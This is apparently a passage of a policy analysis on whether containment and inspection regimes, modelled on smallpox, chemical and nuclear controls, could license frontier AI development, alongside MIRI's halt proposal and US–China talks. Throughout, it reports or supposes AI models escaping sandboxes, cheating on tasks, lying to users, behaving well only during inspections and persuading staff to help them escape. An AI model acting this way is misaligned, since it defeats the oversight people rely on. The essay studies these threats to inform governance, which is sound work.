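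SARS, a coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people in 2003, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within about nine months of the end of the epidemic. In Singapore, a student caught it from a sample that was supposed to contain only West Nile virus. In Taiwan, a researcher became infected while cleaning up a spill in a laboratory of the highest containment level. In Beijing, staff worked with virus they wrongly believed they had inactivated. The outbreak there infected nine people and killed one, the mother of an infected researcher.

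No international agreement made permission for this work depend on regular inspections, so the escapes are better evidence of how difficult containment is than of how well inspections work. The mistakes in Singapore and Beijing resemble Anthropic's belief that its test environments were sealed, because in each case the staff took precautions suited to what they thought they were handling. Infected people became ill, which warned doctors, but the operators of a data centre might get no such warning because stolen weights have no visible effect at the laboratory they came from.

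In July 2014, US government scientists clearing out a storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. CDC tests found live virus in at least two. NBC News' *Smallpox Vials Discovered in Lab Storage Room, CDC Says* notes that international agreement allowed only two official laboratories to keep such samples. WHO teams had inspected one of these, in Atlanta, in 2009 and 2012, but those inspections could not have found vials stored in Maryland.

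The vials were a physical equivalent of an undeclared copy of model weights, although nobody seems to have been hiding them. If the American government could lose track of smallpox by accident, inspectors would have little chance of finding a copy of model weights that a government had deliberately hidden. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, alleged that the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while hosting one of the official stocks. This is one defector's account, but outsiders could not have used the official stock to rule it out.

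### How far the comparison with AI holds

The small number of sites is probably the most useful feature to copy, because every extra site would need its own inspectors and give an attacker another target. WHO can send one team to each of the two smallpox laboratories, although its inspections have sometimes been late. The polio scheme started with about a hundred facilities and too few qualified auditors, and after eight years most of the remaining sites lack full certification. Frontier AI needs so much computing that an agreement could plausibly restrict it to a handful of named facilities in each country.

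An AI agreement could also use named inspectors with a right of entry. The chemical and nuclear treaties have an outside body visit declared sites, whereas the polio scheme relies on each government to certify facilities on its own territory, and the United States and China have fully certified none. If an AI agreement left certification to national authorities, those two governments would probably produce similar results. The agreement should also specify what happens when a facility misses a deadline, because interim permission is easy to extend once people depend on the work.

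Limits on quantity and equipment can also apply to AI. A maximum number of chips is a little like the one-tonne limit, and a cap on outgoing data works much like the 100-litre limit on vessels. Inspectors can check the number of chips and the flow of data without judging anyone's intentions. Advance notice would also help, by letting inspectors see a building before it opened, but the chemical treaty's 180 days would be a long time in AI because a developer could train a more capable model in that period. The parties would also have to revise their thresholds far more often than parties to the older agreements do, since AI models keep becoming more capable while the toxicity of a chemical such as sarin stays the same.

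Quantity limits do not work for the weights themselves, because copying a file removes nothing. Even if someone had copied the weights, the opening and closing stocks in the nuclear formula would both be one file, so the amount unaccounted for would be zero.

Viruses are closer to weights in this respect, because anyone with a live sample can grow more. Scientists can also build some viruses from published genetic sequences, as a Canadian team did with horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in work made public in 2017. Guarding the two official smallpox stocks will not stop someone who can make the virus from its sequence, just as guarding weights will not stop a rival who learns how to train an equivalent model. But growing or building a dangerous virus still takes skill, equipment and time, whereas someone with access to a 2-terabyte file of weights can copy it to an ordinary disk in a few hours.

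A pathogen does not plan its escape. The virus at Pirbright escaped because the drains leaked, and repairing them removed that danger. A capable model might look for another way out, behave well during inspections or persuade someone to help it. Safety records for pathogens and chemicals are therefore weak evidence of how well the same kind of facility would contain a misaligned model.

The last important difference between these materials and AI is commercial value. Few people would gain from a third smallpox laboratory, and a state has little legitimate use for more than a tonne of nerve agent. The permitted work is valuable mainly because it helps protect people from the material, so states can keep it small without giving up much. By contrast, an AI developer earns more when it gives more people access to its model and uses the model for more kinds of work, and its government may also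 gain economically and militarily.

Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, because it is a large industry that has operated under inspection for decades. But a power station can sell electricity while its nuclear material stays on site. An AI laboratory sells the answers, software and designs that its model produces, and a misaligned model could do harm through any of them.

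## Whether the remaining risk justifies continued development

Premise 5 of the argument for substitution is that the harm remaining after containment is worth accepting, given the alternatives. The alternatives are for states to continue without an agreement, halt frontier development, or wait until someone invents an alignment test that a rival can check.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In one of the illustrative cases above, good containment left about a fifth of the harm that would have occurred without it. If the same fraction applied here, the chance of extinction would fall to about 2 per cent. That would be a large improvement on having no agreement, but much worse than a halt that kept anyone from building the dangerous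 models, because states would be accepting a 2 per cent chance of extinction that they could have avoided.

Containment could be worse than no agreement if it encouraged states to build more models. If the conditions cut the expected harm from each model by 60 per cent, but governments felt safe enough to allow three times as many models, total expected harm would rise by a fifth (0.4 × 3 = 1.2).

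### The proposal for a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted that agreement, and they consider a halt the only acceptable answer to the danger of misaligned superintelligence. Their reasons are mostly about alignment. Training produces behaviour that no engineer wrote, and nobody can give a model a chosen goal by adjusting its weights by hand. Developers have not managed to stop current models from cheating on tasks and lying to users, and a similar failure in a system far more capable than people might be impossible to correct. MIRI thinks tighter regulation would not help much, because regulators and international bodies don't know how to align such a system either.

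According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. These limits are strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit, but people could keep using existing models.

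The halt might last for decades. MIRI accepts that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although MIRI thinks the risk of such abuse is worse on the present course. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

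A halt depends on verification as much as containment does, and a hidden data centre could defeat either. But a halt relies more on counting chips, which inspectors do fairly well, and it limits the damage from violations they miss. An undeclared copy made in the fifth year of containment could be of a far more capable model than one made in the first, whereas a copy made during a halt would still be of roughly today's model unless secret research had improved on it. States would depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research, so detecting it is probably the weakest part of the proposal.

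States would still need containment during a halt, because today's models would remain in use and some have already broken into real systems. MIRI's draft provides for this by having a joint technical body coordinate security standards at the monitored facilities.

### Pacing and waiting

Many people inside AI companies want to slow development without stopping it. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". As the Center for AI Safety summarises it, the letter warns that companies may be close to fully automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for people to oversee. No company or country can easily slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, including ways to verify that others are complying.

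In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents, as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, might be able to take over much of the internet.

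In his November essay, Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His argument depends heavily on the third reason, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

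Amodei's case for slowing down also gives some support to a halt. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about misalignment from the weak models that existed then, whereas they can learn a great deal from current ones. If so, researchers could spend a year or two studying existing models without anyone training stronger ones. His worry about authoritarian states is a good objection to democracies stopping alone, but a weaker one to MIRI's proposal, which would have China stop at the same time.

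If states required developers to meet an alignment condition that states could check, development would have to stop until a test for it existed and developers passed it. Nobody knows when such a test will exist, but developers that could not continue without one would have a strong commercial reason to help invent it. Permission based on containment removes that reason, because developers can continue without a test.

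### What the United States and China have discussed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the official Chinese account. By mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

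The United States has modest aims for the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

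When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. None of these steps concerns weight security, inspections or limits on training. It is unclear whether the November round on AI took place, because Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on November 24 as scheduled for that month. In the accompanying column, Gilad Abiri suggests the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

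Chinese commentators mostly want rules for competition. Zhang Rui (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, writes that the two countries need institutions to manage their competition over chips and frontier models, because it is unrealistic to expect it to stop. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a Chinese state-media account, calls for a shared definition of serious risk and binding rules on how quickly each side must report a model that has escaped or gone out of control. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) argues that AI must stay under human control, but that closed development and technological barriers raise the cost of innovation.

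Containment conditions would fit this outlook better than a halt, since both countries could keep competing. But the conditions would conflict with the Chinese practice of publishing strong models, and the Chinese government might suspect that they were another attempt to hold its companies back. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators attributed American interest in talks to a fear of losing the AI race.

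So for now, the realistic alternative to containment is no agreement, which favours premise 5. That could change after a serious accident. The two governments also don't have to choose between a halt and a containment agreement yet, because both would begin in much the same way. MIRI's suggested path to a halt starts with domestic chip tracking, some sharing of information and research on verification. Secure channels between senior officials come next, and the new incident channel is at least a small step towards this.

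### What the conditions would gain

Good security makes it easier for a developer to slow down. Suppose an American laboratory is nine months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and spends six months studying its model before it trains the next one. If nobody steals the weights, the laboratory is still three months ahead when it resumes. If the rival steals them on the first day and continues at its usual speed, the laboratory ends up six months behind. A government that expects theft therefore has a reason to oppose any delay.

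Real leads are about this size. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone. Security removes the quickest way to lose this time, but it can't preserve all of it, because rivals also catch up through published models, copied outputs and leaked methods.

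Weight security would be useful even if the model were aligned, since a thief could still misuse it. If fears about misalignment turned out to be exaggerated, a long halt would have deprived the world of a great deal for little benefit, while most of the spending on security would still have been useful. This is probably why people on both sides of the debate about a halt support weight security. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for laws that would require strong protection of weights and independent tests, and let the government block dangerous releases.

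The conditions might also give researchers more time to work on alignment. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Meeting strict security requirements does slow a company down. During a security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. But engineers working on security are not researching alignment. An agreement could require alignment research as well, though inspectors would have trouble telling some of it from ordinary training.

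The Center for AI Safety expects capabilities to advance faster than security by default, thinks robust containment will probably take years to achieve, and predicts more escapes unless states deliberately slow AI development. Under a strict agreement, a laboratory that could not contain its next model would have to wait until it could. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. That delay was short, however. If laboratories needed three years to reach the required level of security, governments would come under great pressure to lower the requirement.

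### Objections and replies

Anthropic wrote after its incidents that containment and monitoring can catch a model's dangerous actions but do not address why it took them. A laboratory could comply with every condition for three years and learn nothing about its model's aims. Supporters can rightly reply that researchers have to study capable models somewhere, and that a sealed facility is a better place for it than a public service. That justifies running the model for research, but not letting it write security software for the rest of the world.

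People may also mistake permission for proof of safety. A health minister who hears that an international body has approved a model might let hospitals rely on it, even though the inspectors checked only seals, cables and chips. To prevent this, the permit could state which site it covers, when it expires, and that nobody has established what the model's aims are. Officials who read the permit would then understand its limits, but newspapers and company advertisements would probably still call the model "approved".

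Tight security keeps out independent researchers as well as spies. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht observes that people concerned about safety were glad when two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, got the job of investigating the Hugging Face incident. He thinks they would have been much less happy if an intelligence agency had got it. He adds that once information is classified, the agencies that hold it can always argue that only they know enough to make decisions.

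Amodei's embedded evaluators are a partial answer. They would have continuing access to a company's models and training processes, somewhat like the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and could report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Ten vetted people inside an SL5 facility would be useful, but they could not replace the hundreds of researchers who might otherwise find a flaw the laboratory missed. The United States and China would also get little reassurance from each other's evaluators.

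The objection about power is harder to answer. If only 200 people may use a model that is far better than any public one at planning, hacking or designing weapons, they and whoever commands them gain an advantage over everyone else. Leicht expects American control to move towards the president's officials and the intelligence agencies, and notes that a recent executive order gives the National Security Agency a central part in deciding which models are matters of national security. According to the Center for AI Safety, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called it dangerous to believe that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. Meta has an interest in the matter because it sells AI widely, but the concern is reasonable. Amodei partly shares it, as he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

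Leicht nevertheless thinks the case for tighter security is too strong to defeat. He would spread the power by involving civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators, and by protecting whistleblowers. An international agreement could also bar governments from using the contained model for surveillance, weapons or domestic politics, but inspectors would find this very hard to check, as they would any limit on a model's tasks. MIRI's halt would reduce the danger of concentrated power by stopping anyone from building a much more powerful model, although it would give great authority to the American and Chinese officials who ran it.

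Laboratories would press for looser limits because they earn more when more people use their models. Facing large bills for chips and buildings, a company permitted 200 users would soon ask for 2,000, and its government might support it for fear of falling behind. States could relieve some of this pressure by letting companies sell weaker models freely and applying the conditions only to the most capable ones. They could also make permissions expire automatically, so that a company would have to persuade both governments to renew its permission rather than just keep one of them from objecting.

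### Few sites and short permissions

Suppose a facility has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. Over five years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. If ten such facilities operate for five years and their breaches are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

| Number of sites | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
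| 2 | 4% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |

To bring the five-year figure for ten sites back down to 10 per cent, operators would have to cut the yearly chance at each site tenfold, to about 0.2 per cent. Closing nine sites would have the same effect and would be much easier to verify. The United States and China would each presumably insist on at least one site of their own, so the row for two sites is the most relevant to an agreement between them.

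Real breaches would not be fully independent. If all ten sites used the same chips and software, a single flaw might expose all of them. The chance of at least one breach would then be lower than 64 per cent, but the worst outcome would be more serious.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same while models become more capable. If the yearly chance of a breach at one site starts at 2 per cent and doubles each year, it reaches 32 per cent in the fifth year, and the chance of at least one breach over the five years is about 51 per cent. States that granted a five-year permission based on the first year's risk would badly underestimate this total. Yearly renewal gives states regular chances to stop, though it does not by itself make the site safer. If they refused renewal once the yearly chance passed 5 per cent, the site would operate for two years, with a total risk of about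 6 per cent.

Restricting development to a few sites concentrates power further, because fewer organisations would have the strongest models. An agreement could offset this by giving more parties a say over each site, such as evaluators from several countries and a court that hears staff complaints. But each additional person with access to the weights is another possible route for theft, so the agreement would have to give most of these people authority over the site without that access.

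### Three claims about containment

Supporters of containment conditions may be claiming any of three quite different things.

Containment can't fully replace evidence of alignment for a capable model, because inspectors can't rule out an undeclared copy and a misaligned model can do serious harm through work that its operators have approved. Containment could more plausibly replace that evidence for a weak model, but much of the assurance would then come from tests of the model's abilities.

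Others may mean that states should require containment in addition to the best available evidence of alignment. This position is easy to defend, and the main disagreement is about cost. Anthropic asked for higher standards of both security and alignment before it would train its next model, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also require examining both. Adding evidence of alignment does not solve the problem that made containment attractive as a substitute, because a rival still can't check that evidence. Each state's inspectors could confirm the physical conditions, but the state would have to accept the evidence about the model partly on trust.

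Containment could justify permission temporarily, up to a stated level of capability. The agreement might let each country operate one named site for a year, provided that the model could not escape from a replica of its enclave and that nobody used it to design a successor. The permission would end if the model exceeded the capability limit or when the year ran out. The parties could borrow a procedure from MIRI's draft, in which the joint technical body examines a model at checkpoints during training and can pause the run.

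Testing against such a limit takes many trials. If a model escapes once in 1,000 tries, 3,000 independent trials would reveal at least one escape about 95 per cent of the time. If it escapes once in 10,000 tries, the same test would record no escapes about three times in four. A laboratory that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about one escape every day. The limit therefore has to reflect how heavily the laboratory will use the model, and it needs a wide margin in case the model behaves better in tests than in use.

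There may be only a narrow range of capability in which a model is useful enough to justify these precautions and an available facility can still contain it. Current models have escaped from sandboxes, and SL5 facilities may not be ready before 2028 or 2029. Unless states slow training, by the time the facilities are ready, models may be too capable for them to contain. For now, temporary permission is easier to justify for running and studying existing models than for training stronger ones.
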